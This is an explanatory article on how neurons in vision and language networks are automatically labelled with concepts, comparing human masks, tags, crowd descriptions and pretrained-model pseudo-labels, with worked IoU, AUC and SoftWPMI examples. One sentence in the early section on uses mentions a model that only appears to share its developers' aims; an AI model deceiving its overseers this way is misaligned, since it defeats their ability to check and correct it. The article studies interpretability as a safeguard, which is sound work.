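# Labelled concept examples in the automated explanation of neurons

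## What a neuron explanation is and where labels enter

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, which is called its activation for that input. In many layers the activation is a single number. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a neuron (also called a "unit" or "channel") produces a map of numbers, one for each region of the image. In a language model, a neuron produces one number for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

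Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not decide what each neuron will respond to, so they have to find out afterwards. A neuron explanation is a word, phrase or logical formula meant to describe which inputs activate a neuron. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on other grass.

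Such descriptions have practical uses. Hernandez and colleagues used them to look for neurons that respond to human faces in networks trained on pictures with the faces blurred. They also made an image classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to printed text, in a case where the text happened to coincide with the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, connects the wider effort to safety, because tests of behaviour alone can miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Early researchers inspected neurons by hand, but this does not scale. Even GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons of this kind. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) cites that figure from the first attempt to describe them all.

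Automated methods therefore describe the neurons, and they need a way to identify which inputs show which concept. People can label examples, which is slow and expensive, or a pretrained model can do it much more cheaply but with errors of its own. Do human labels make the explanations more accurate, and how much extra time and money do they take?

### Matching activations to concepts

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A good explanation therefore has to account for inputs with low activations as well as high ones. The definition leaves out the neuron's effect on the network's output, which can differ from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the language model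 Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Most methods for explaining the input side of a neuron share one structure. The researcher runs a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the probing dataset, through the network and records the activations of neuron k as the activation vector aₖ. For each candidate concept t, the researcher then obtains a concept vector cₜ of the same length, whose i-th entry is 1 if the concept is present in xᵢ and 0 if it is not (or a probability in between). A scoring rule s(aₖ, cₜ) measures how well the two vectors agree, and the concept with the highest score becomes the explanation.

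Take an invented neuron and eight invented images, and count the neuron as active when its activation exceeds 5:

| Image | Activation | Active? | "boat" | "water" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing boat on a lake | 9.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterfall in a forest | 8.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ferry in a harbour | 7.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indoor swimming pool | 7.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat on a trailer in a car park | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
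| Wheat field | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bookshelf | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Street with parked cars | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column of activations is the activation vector, and the last three columns are concept vectors. "Water" matches the neuron on every image. "Boat" misses the waterfall and the pool and wrongly includes the trailer. "Outdoors" covers three of the four active images, but also three of the four inactive ones. Intersection over union (IoU), a common score, divides the number of images that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both. It is 1 for "water", 0.43 for "outdoors" and 0.40 for "boat".

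The result depends on the labels in two ways. If the annotator overlooked the pool when marking water, the IoU of the correct explanation would fall to 0.75, although the neuron is the same. If "water" were missing from the list of candidates, called the concept set, the method would still return an answer, "outdoors", by a small margin over "boat". The low score would be the only sign of a problem. This second problem occurs in practice. Hernandez and colleagues report a neuron for splashes of water, and the concept sets of the older methods they compared had no clear equivalent for "splashes".

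### Where the concept vector comes from

Methods differ in their scoring rules and probing datasets, but mainly in who or what fills in the concept columns.

The most detailed human label is a mask, which marks the pixels of an image that show a concept. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017), on which much later work builds, compares masks with a neuron's activation map, so its vectors have an entry for every pixel. Unlike labels for whole images, masks can separate a neuron that activates on boats from one that activates on the water around them even if every boat in the dataset is afloat, because the two neurons are active in different parts of the image.

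A tag indicates only that a concept occurs somewhere in the input. Masks can be turned into tags by discarding the outlines. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* with ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 images with pixel-level labels for objects and their parts. They kept only the list of objects in each image, for simplicity and to keep the computation manageable.

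They added a knowledge base, a structured collection of concepts and the relations between them. Theirs is a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia, and they linked each tag to the class with exactly the same name. In the invented example, an annotator might have tagged the first four images "lake", "waterfall", "harbour" and "swimming pool" without ever writing "water". The concept vector for "water" would then be all zeros if it were built from the tags alone. A hierarchy that places all four classes under water fills in the missing entries, and a reasoning program can then propose "water" as the concept that the active images share and the inactive ones lack. The program can also join classes with a logical "and". A knowledge base therefore provides many more concepts for an explanation without any further labelling. However, it cannot supply an object that the annotator overlooked,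 and linking by name may match a tag to the wrong meaning, such as "crane" the bird instead of the machine.

Human-written descriptions are a different kind of label, because they attach to a neuron rather than an input. For their system MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues used about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. For each neuron, they collected the 15 images with the highest activations and highlighted the regions where the neuron was active. Three crowd workers per neuron then described what the regions had in common, producing about 60,000 descriptions in total. The workers could write anything, including descriptions such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" that no list of object names would contain. But they did not see inputs on which the neuron was weakly active or inactive.

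A pseudo-label is a concept label that comes from a pretrained model rather than a person. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) gets its pseudo-labels from CLIP, a network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. When Dalal and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect for comparison, they used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set. CLIP can score every image against all of these words, which no annotator could do, but its scores depend on how well it represents the images and may be inaccurate for specialised material such as medical scans.

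The last option is to start from a concept rather than an existing image and have a generator draw it, so that the prompt serves as the label. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose concepts, generates five images of each, and measures how strongly the neuron activates on them. The concept set is therefore open-ended, and on average a quarter of the concepts found were missing from predefined vocabularies. The label is right only if the generator draws what the prompt asks for, with little else in the image. If it puts every boat on water, the images can't separate the two concepts, a problem that masks avoid.

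### Generating, training and checking

The phrase "use labelled data" may mean quite different things in different papers, and much confusion about the value of labels comes from treating these meanings as the same.

Labels can help to generate an explanation, as in the table, where the search runs over the labelled columns. Network Dissection and the method of Dalal and colleagues both work this way. Both need labelled inputs to explain each new network, but the same labelled dataset can be reused.

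Labels can also be used to train a model that then writes explanations on its own, as in MILAN. People annotate only once, at the start, and later networks need no new annotations, provided that the trained model works on neurons unlike those it learned from.

Finally, researchers can use labels to check an existing explanation, however it was produced. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the most common check is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. CLIP-Dissect is "label-free" in the sense that its search needs no human labels for the probing images, but Oikarinen and Weng still used human raters to evaluate its results. Researchers can also check an explanation without human raters, by having a language model predict from the explanation alone where the neuron will activate and comparing the prediction with the recorded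 activations. Many scores are in use, and which of them are reliable is a separate question.

When the same labels are used to generate and test an explanation, an explanation chosen because of a labelling mistake will also do well in the test, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise that the evaluation data should not overlap with the data used to produce the explanation. Even separate data may test something other than accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human descriptions of neurons in networks held out from training. Agreement between them shows that MILAN imitates the annotators well, but not that the annotators described the neurons correctly. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison mainly a sanity check.

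### Polysemantic neurons

Often a neuron seems to have no single right explanation, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, another on hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts.

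A one-word label cannot fully describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on all 50 lipstick images and all 50 boar images in a probing dataset, and on no others. The label "lipstick" covers only half of these images, so its IoU is 0.5, as is that of "boar". Even perfect masks would not raise either score. A richer form of explanation can, such as the formula "lipstick OR boar", which scores 1. Free-text explanations can still omit a concept. In one of MILAN's published failures, the description of a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes.

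Several newer methods allow more than one label per neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), also by Oikarinen and Weng, describes a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts, so that lipstick and boar can each have a weight. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts the texts that strongly activate a unit of a language model into clusters and labels each cluster separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses one language-model agent to split a description into independent conditions for activation.

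Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. The usual account is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and individual neurons end up with unrelated roles. Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main role and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that some neurons are polysemantic but find that most have a single role or one that clearly dominates. The study's written descriptions predict whether a neuron will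 fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages are random text. This is a fairly lenient test, because if a neuron fires on terriers, the description "dogs" would distinguish its passages from random text nearly as well as "terriers" would.

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a single word still fails to describe a neuron that responds to lipstick in one image and a boar in another, even if the neuron never contributes both concepts at once.

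Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one concept, as both Goodfire pieces acknowledge, and that depends partly on the concept set. If the available labels are "clock" and "lock", clock faces and combination locks count as two unrelated concepts. If the list also includes "dial", they may count as one, with only the birds falling outside it.

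## Methods that compare neurons with human-labelled examples

The first automated methods took their concept sets from data that people had already labelled. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five labelled image collections into one dataset to cover concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. The dataset was called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled".

### Masks and single concepts

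| Category | Concepts | Source of the labels | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

Most labels are masks, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left", and kept only concepts with at least ten images.

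To explain a neuron in a convolutional network, they then proceed as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network, which needs no further training, and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image. The maps are coarse, perhaps 7 by 7 values, so the method fills in the pixels between these values by interpolation.
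4. Mark every pixel above the threshold as active.
5. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the active pixels and the concept's masks over the whole dataset. Images with no labels in the concept's category are left out, because an image that nobody labelled for texture can't count for or against a texture.
6. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept.

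Suppose a small invented dataset has 2 million pixels, all labelled for objects. The neuron is active on 0.5% of them, or 10,000 pixels.

| Concept | Pixels in its masks | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 / 14,000 = 0.143 |
| "pier" | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 / 11,500 = 0.130 |
| "water" | 200,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 / 203,500 = 0.032 |

The denominator for "boat" is 10,000 + 6,000 − 2,000, because the 2,000 shared pixels are counted only once. The neuron is labelled a boat detector, although nearly two thirds of its active pixels show water. "Water" covers so much of the dataset that even if all the neuron's active pixels showed water, its IoU would be only 10,000 / 200,000 = 0.05. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore less lenient than it looks. IoU also favours concepts whose masks cover about as many pixels as the neuron's active area. Bau and colleagues found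 that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

Bau and colleagues also used the method to check whether single neurons are the right thing to label. Earlier researchers had found random mixtures of neurons just as interpretable as the neurons themselves. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with random mixtures that preserved all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. At least when measured with Broden's concepts, individual neurons in this network were more interpretable than random mixtures of them.

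Human raters looked at the 15 image regions that activated a neuron most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Both comparisons cover only neurons that people had been able to interpret. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe most of the neurons there.

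The method's main limitation is that its fixed list of concepts has gaps. A neuron whose concept is missing can score as low as a neuron with no clear concept. The method sometimes assigns a neighbouring label instead. For one neuron that a human annotator labelled "horizontal lines", Network Dissection returned "crosswalk". The labels also depend on the choice of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels when they switched from one part of Broden to another. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) avoids a fixed list by using a segmentation model to draw masks for any concept the user types in.

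### Formulas instead of single words

Even when the right labels exist, a single label may not be enough to describe a neuron. Network Dissection labels one neuron in the scene classifier ResNet-18 "bullring", but the neuron responds to most kinds of sports field. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Broden's masks, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score, but let an explanation be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

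The operators work on the masks pixel by pixel. If no pixel in the invented dataset is labelled both "boat" and "pier", the mask for "boat OR pier" has 9,000 pixels, of which 3,500 are active. The IoU is 3,500 / 15,500, or 0.226, well above the score of either word alone. AND keeps only the pixels that two masks share, and AND NOT removes one mask from another. For example, Mu and Andreas found a neuron described by "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

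Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. With their 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a three-concept formula one term at a time. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept and connective, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

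In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing more than ten added little. For the "bullring" neuron, IoU rose from 0.05 with a single concept to 0.17 with a formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields.

Some of this gain is automatic, because a longer maximum length only adds candidates, so the best possible score can't fall. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that long formulas can inflate IoU. For example, if a formula has an IoU of 0.06, about the average for a single concept, joining it by OR to a concept that doesn't overlap with it will raise the score even if the neuron is active on only 6% of the new concept's pixels.

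Mu and Andreas therefore also read the formulas. They judged that 69% of 128 randomly chosen neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. The meaningful group included 28 neurons whose formulas listed words with no obvious connection, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things all have vertical rails, which Broden does not label. A formula can thus indicate a missing concept by listing things that show it, but the neuron will look polysemantic unless a person examines the images and works out what the concept is.

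Beam search can miss the best formula because it can't undo an early choice. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, within a maximum length. The search calculates upper and lower bounds on the IoU that extensions of each partial formula could reach, and discards a partial formula if its upper bound is below another's lower bound. On Broden, where masks often overlap, beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

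The loss in IoU was small, with the affected ResNet-18 neurons averaging 0.073 under beam search and 0.077 under the optimal search. But formulas with the same score can differ in meaning. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support this. The optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the data equally well without suggesting this.

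Mu and Andreas also tested a text network, for which most labels need no human annotator because a word is its own label. The network classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The concepts were mainly the words in each sentence, their parts of speech (which a program assigned) and how many words the sentences shared. Many of the resulting formulas revealed crude shortcuts. One neuron, which pushed the network towards "contradiction", was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. The neurons with the highest IoU tended to be active when the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image network the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron that a simple formula explains well therefore does not necessarily help the network.

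### Weaker activations

All these explanations cover only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate formula of three concepts in each range. This would have been slow with the original search, which took over an hour per neuron for the top range alone. They sped up the search by first estimating the highest IoU each formula could have, from the sizes and outer limits of its masks, and calculating the exact IoU only for formulas that might have the highest. This cut the exact calculations per neuron from about 40,000 to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

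In ResNet-18, the strongest activations tended to correspond to specific objects and weaker ones to more general surroundings, such as buildings or sky. One neuron responded to streets at every activation level, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. For another, the concept changed from windmills to closets to amusement parks.

In the lowest range, the formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, so they treat these as default answers that the search returns when activations are effectively random. They found default answers for 93% of neurons in the lowest range, 37% in the next, and almost none above that. The lowest range also had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the top range, presumably because weak activations cover large areas, which overlap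 with large masks by chance. IoU scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and a high score may be only weak evidence that a formula describes what the neuron detects.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found at the top of the activation range. They call the judgement subjective, and their standard was stricter, since they counted a neuron as polysemantic unless its formulas in all five ranges were related. Still, a neuron that seems to have a single meaning at its highest activations may respond more weakly to other things.

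The five formulas still need masks, and they can still use only the concepts that the masks cover.

### Tags instead of masks

Few datasets have masks, and many neurons output a single number instead of an activation map that could be compared with a mask. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that needs only tags. If a neuron produces a map, INVERT reduces it to one number per image, usually the average. It then scores a concept by the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen image without it. Statisticians call this probability the AUC, for "area under the curve". A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated concept scores about 0.5.

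In the earlier example of eight images and a neuron that responds to water, each of the four images with water has a higher activation than each of the four without, so the AUC of "water" is 1. "Boat" is present in three images and absent from five, which makes 15 pairs. The image with a boat has the higher activation in 12 of them, so the AUC of "boat" is 0.80. The AUC of "outdoors" is 0.67. "Water", the correct concept, scores highest on both IoU and AUC, but "outdoors" scores slightly higher than "boat" on IoU and lower on AUC.

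AUC can be high even when a concept misses most of the images that activate the neuron. Suppose an annotator tagged only the first of the eight images, the rowing boat, as "lake". That image has the highest activation, so "lake" gets an AUC of 1, the same as "water", although it misses three of the four images that activate the neuron. Its IoU would be only 0.25. Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed the problem in real networks. When they deleted half of the labels for a correct concept, AUC often did not drop, whereas IoU nearly always dropped.

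Bykov and colleagues knew that their search favoured narrow concepts, so they let the user set a minimum share of images that an explanation must cover. INVERT also builds formulas by beam search. For one ResNet-18 neuron, it returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3% of the images. With a minimum of 1%, it returned "(public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car", which had an AUC of 0.82. The broader terms came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which added 473 categories to the 1,000 human-labelled classes in the image collection ImageNet.

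To compare INVERT with Network Dissection, Bykov and colleagues used output neurons, whose correct explanations they knew in advance. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73–87% of neurons and Network Dissection for only 19–20%. The test was hardly fair, because each output neuron produces a single number, which has no location for a mask to match, and the masks were only rectangles made from bounding boxes. On two networks that produce maps, the methods tied at 95% on one, and INVERT led by 99% to 95% on the other, a difference of about three neurons. These results show that tags can be enough to identify what a neuron responds to when the correct concept is among the candidates, but not that masks make explanations worse.

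INVERT ignores where in the image the neuron is active. In one layer of ResNet-18, its single-concept explanations had a lower mean IoU than Network Dissection's (0.006 compared with 0.058) but a higher AUC (0.90 compared with 0.84), so each method did best on the score it was built to maximise. For one neuron, Network Dissection chose "car" and INVERT chose "ocean". Ocean scenes were among the images with the highest average activation, but "ocean" had an IoU of 0. Bykov and colleagues see this as a failure of IoU. It could equally mean that the neuron responds to something that tends to appear with the ocean, and it isn't possible to tell which is true from tags.

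INVERT also gives misleading explanations when the dataset lacks a concept, though adding one takes less work than it does with masks. INVERT first described a neuron in an ImageNet classifier as "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to recognise Chinese watermarks, so they pasted random Chinese text onto 50 images and Latin text onto another 50, and added these to the dataset. The explanation changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. They needed no annotators to tag the new images because they had made the watermarks themselves, but they had to suspect which concept was missing before they could add it.

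### Descriptions instead of a list of concepts

MILAN, the system trained on crowd workers' descriptions of neurons, avoids this problem because it does not use a list. The workers described neurons from two kinds of image classifier (AlexNet and ResNet-152), an image generator (BigGAN) and DINO, a network that learns from images without labels.

A model trained simply to imitate people would tend to choose safe descriptions that fit almost anything. MILAN therefore combines two probabilities. One, p(d | E), is the probability that a person would write description d after seeing E, the set of image regions that activate the neuron most. The other, p(d), is the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

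log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where λ controls how heavily the score penalises common descriptions. With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, a measure of how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known.

Suppose that, for a neuron, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 in general, while for "dog noses" the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.001. "Animals" is more probable given the regions, but with λ = 1 it scores 0.7 and "dog noses" scores 4.1. Hernandez and colleagues found that such a strong penalty led to clumsy sentences because it also penalises ordinary words like "the". They set λ to 0.2 and considered only the 50 candidates that a beam search found most probable given the regions. "Dog noses" still scores higher with this λ, at −1.4 compared with −1.7 for "animals".

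They trained the model on some of the annotated networks and tested it on others to see whether it could describe neurons unlike those it had learned from. They measured agreement with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts and gives higher scores to closer matches.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the neurons in a network | The other 10% | 0.28–0.52 |
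| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO, a vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Networks trained on Places365 | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Networks trained on ImageNet | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The model lost only some accuracy on unfamiliar networks, even on DINO, whose design differs from that of every network it had trained on. The scores look low, but human annotators also agreed little with each other. Their descriptions of the same neuron had an average BERTScore of 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. This low agreement limits how much we can learn from any comparison with human descriptions.

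Hernandez and colleagues also ran the older methods on networks held out from training. MILAN scored 0.31–0.38, Network Dissection 0.21–0.25 and compositional explanations 0.01–0.03. Compositional explanations scored so low partly because they are logical formulas, and people don't write descriptions that way. Network Dissection also had the advantage of masks from segmentation models with a larger vocabulary. These scores are therefore mostly of historical interest as measures of accuracy. The same is true of the small improvement reported in *DeViL* (2023), which trained a later model on the same human descriptions and scored 0.382 on average to MILAN's 0.362.

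MILAN can combine words in ways that no annotator did, but it does badly with things its training descriptions rarely mention. It described a neuron for various yellow and green things, including brass instruments, as "noodle dishes", and a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". For a neuron that was active on the crowd at sports events, it wrote "athletes", describing the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its descriptions were also shorter than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5. A low IoU gives some warning when Broden lacks a concept, but "noodle dishes" reads as fluently as a correct description, so only someone who looks at the images will notice the mistake.

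## Methods that use pretrained models instead of human labels

MILAN needs human annotators to write its training descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the annotators with CLIP, which has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of images with accompanying text to make the two lists similar when an image and a text belong together and dissimilar otherwise. It can therefore score how well any word fits any image, even if nobody has labelled an example of that word.

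### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect needs a network to explain, a set of images without labels, and a list of words. The images and the words can come from different sources. The method has three steps:

1. For every image and every word, calculate the similarity between CLIP's two lists of numbers. This gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the images through the network and record the neuron's activation for each. If the neuron produces a map, take the average.
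3. Score each word by how well its column matches the activations, and label the neuron with the highest-scoring word.

The scoring rule in the third step greatly affects accuracy. In a test on neurons with known functions, cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two columns of numbers, picked the right word for 16% of neurons, while the rule that Oikarinen and Weng adopted picked it for 95%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

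Their rule, called SoftWPMI, is a relative of MILAN's score. It first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities that add up to 1 across the word list. For a set B of images that strongly activate the neuron, the score of word t is then

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | B) is the product of the word's probabilities for the images in B, and p(t) is the average of this product over all neurons in the layer, each with its own set of images. In the experiments λ was 1, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two.

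Suppose that B contains the four images with water from the first section, and that CLIP gives these invented probabilities:

| | "boat" | "water" | "place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing boat on a lake | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Waterfall in a forest | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ferry in a harbour | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Indoor swimming pool | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product, p(t \| B) | 0.00004 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
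| Average over the layer, p(t) | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.0075 |
| Score | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

"Boat" has a tiny product because two of the images show no boat. "Place" fits the four images slightly better than "water" does, but it also fits the images of most other neurons in the layer, so "water" gets the highest score.

Nobody knows how many images belong in B, so the "soft" part of the rule gives each image a probability w of belonging. This probability falls steadily from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. Each image contributes a factor of 1 − w + w × p(t | image) to the product. If the top image lacks the concept, it can shrink the product to as little as 0.002 of its value, but the hundredth image can shrink it only to 0.03. Images below the hundredth place have no influence, although *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that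 the top 100 account for only about 1.5% of a typical neuron's effect on the output of ResNet-50.

The figure of 95% comes from the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. It is the result of an easy test, because the word list consisted of the 1,000 correct answers and the images came from ImageNet's own validation set. With images from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, accuracy fell to 46%. Oikarinen and Weng also tried other word lists, most of which lack many of the class names. They measured how close the chosen word came in meaning to the right one, using a language model that gives about 1 for a perfect match:

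| Word list | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 most common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 most common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 most common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

Network Dissection scored 0.30 on the same neurons and MILAN 0.28.

In a fairer comparison, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both used Broden's images and concepts. The test covered 267 output neurons of a scene classifier, each with a class name that appears in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named exactly the right class for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's human labels. The methods also score concepts differently, so this result does not show that CLIP's labels are better than human ones.

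CLIP-Dissect can name concepts that don't appear in any image in the probing dataset, whereas IoU would be 0 for any such concept. Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators compare the labels given to 500 of them with the ten images that activated each neuron most. The evaluators judged 66% of the labels to be good, counting a partial match as half. Crowd workers gave the labels an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so a middling rating does little to show whether a label is right.

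The main practical advantage is speed. Labelling the 3,904 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 took 3 minutes and 50 seconds. On the same hardware, MILAN took 56 minutes, Network Dissection over 4 hours and compositional explanations well over 14 hours. These times exclude labelling Broden and training CLIP.

### Describe-and-Dissect

A single word is often too little for a hidden neuron. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which writes short phrases and needs no word list. It chains several pretrained models together:

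1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most, including crops of the regions where it is most active.
2. Caption each one with BLIP, an image-captioning model.
3. Have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo shorten the captions and write five phrases that summarise what most of them have in common.
4. Have the image generator Stable Diffusion draw ten images of each phrase, and run all 50 through the network.
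5. Choose a phrase according to how strongly its images activate the neuron, compared with those of the other phrases, and how closely CLIP finds that they resemble the original images.

The generated images are meant to separate things that occur together. If every image that activates a neuron shows a shark in blue water, the captions aren't enough to tell whether the neuron responds to the shark or the water. New images of sharks and of blue water might be, if the generator can produce one without the other. In a test on 200 hidden neurons, using generated images to choose among the five phrases, instead of taking the first one, raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, so most of the quality comes from the captions and the summary.

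On ResNet-50's output neurons, the phrases had a similarity of 0.46 to the class names, compared with 0.28 for MILAN. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this test because its word list may contain the class names. With a list of 20,000 English words, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 on the same measure. The evidence that free text is better therefore comes from the hidden neurons, where crowd workers preferred the phrases to the older methods' labels.

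Bai and colleagues also tried to use the human descriptions collected for MILAN as ground truth for hidden neurons, but gave up. The annotators had disagreed so much that giving every neuron the vague label "depictions" matched their descriptions better, on average, than any method did.

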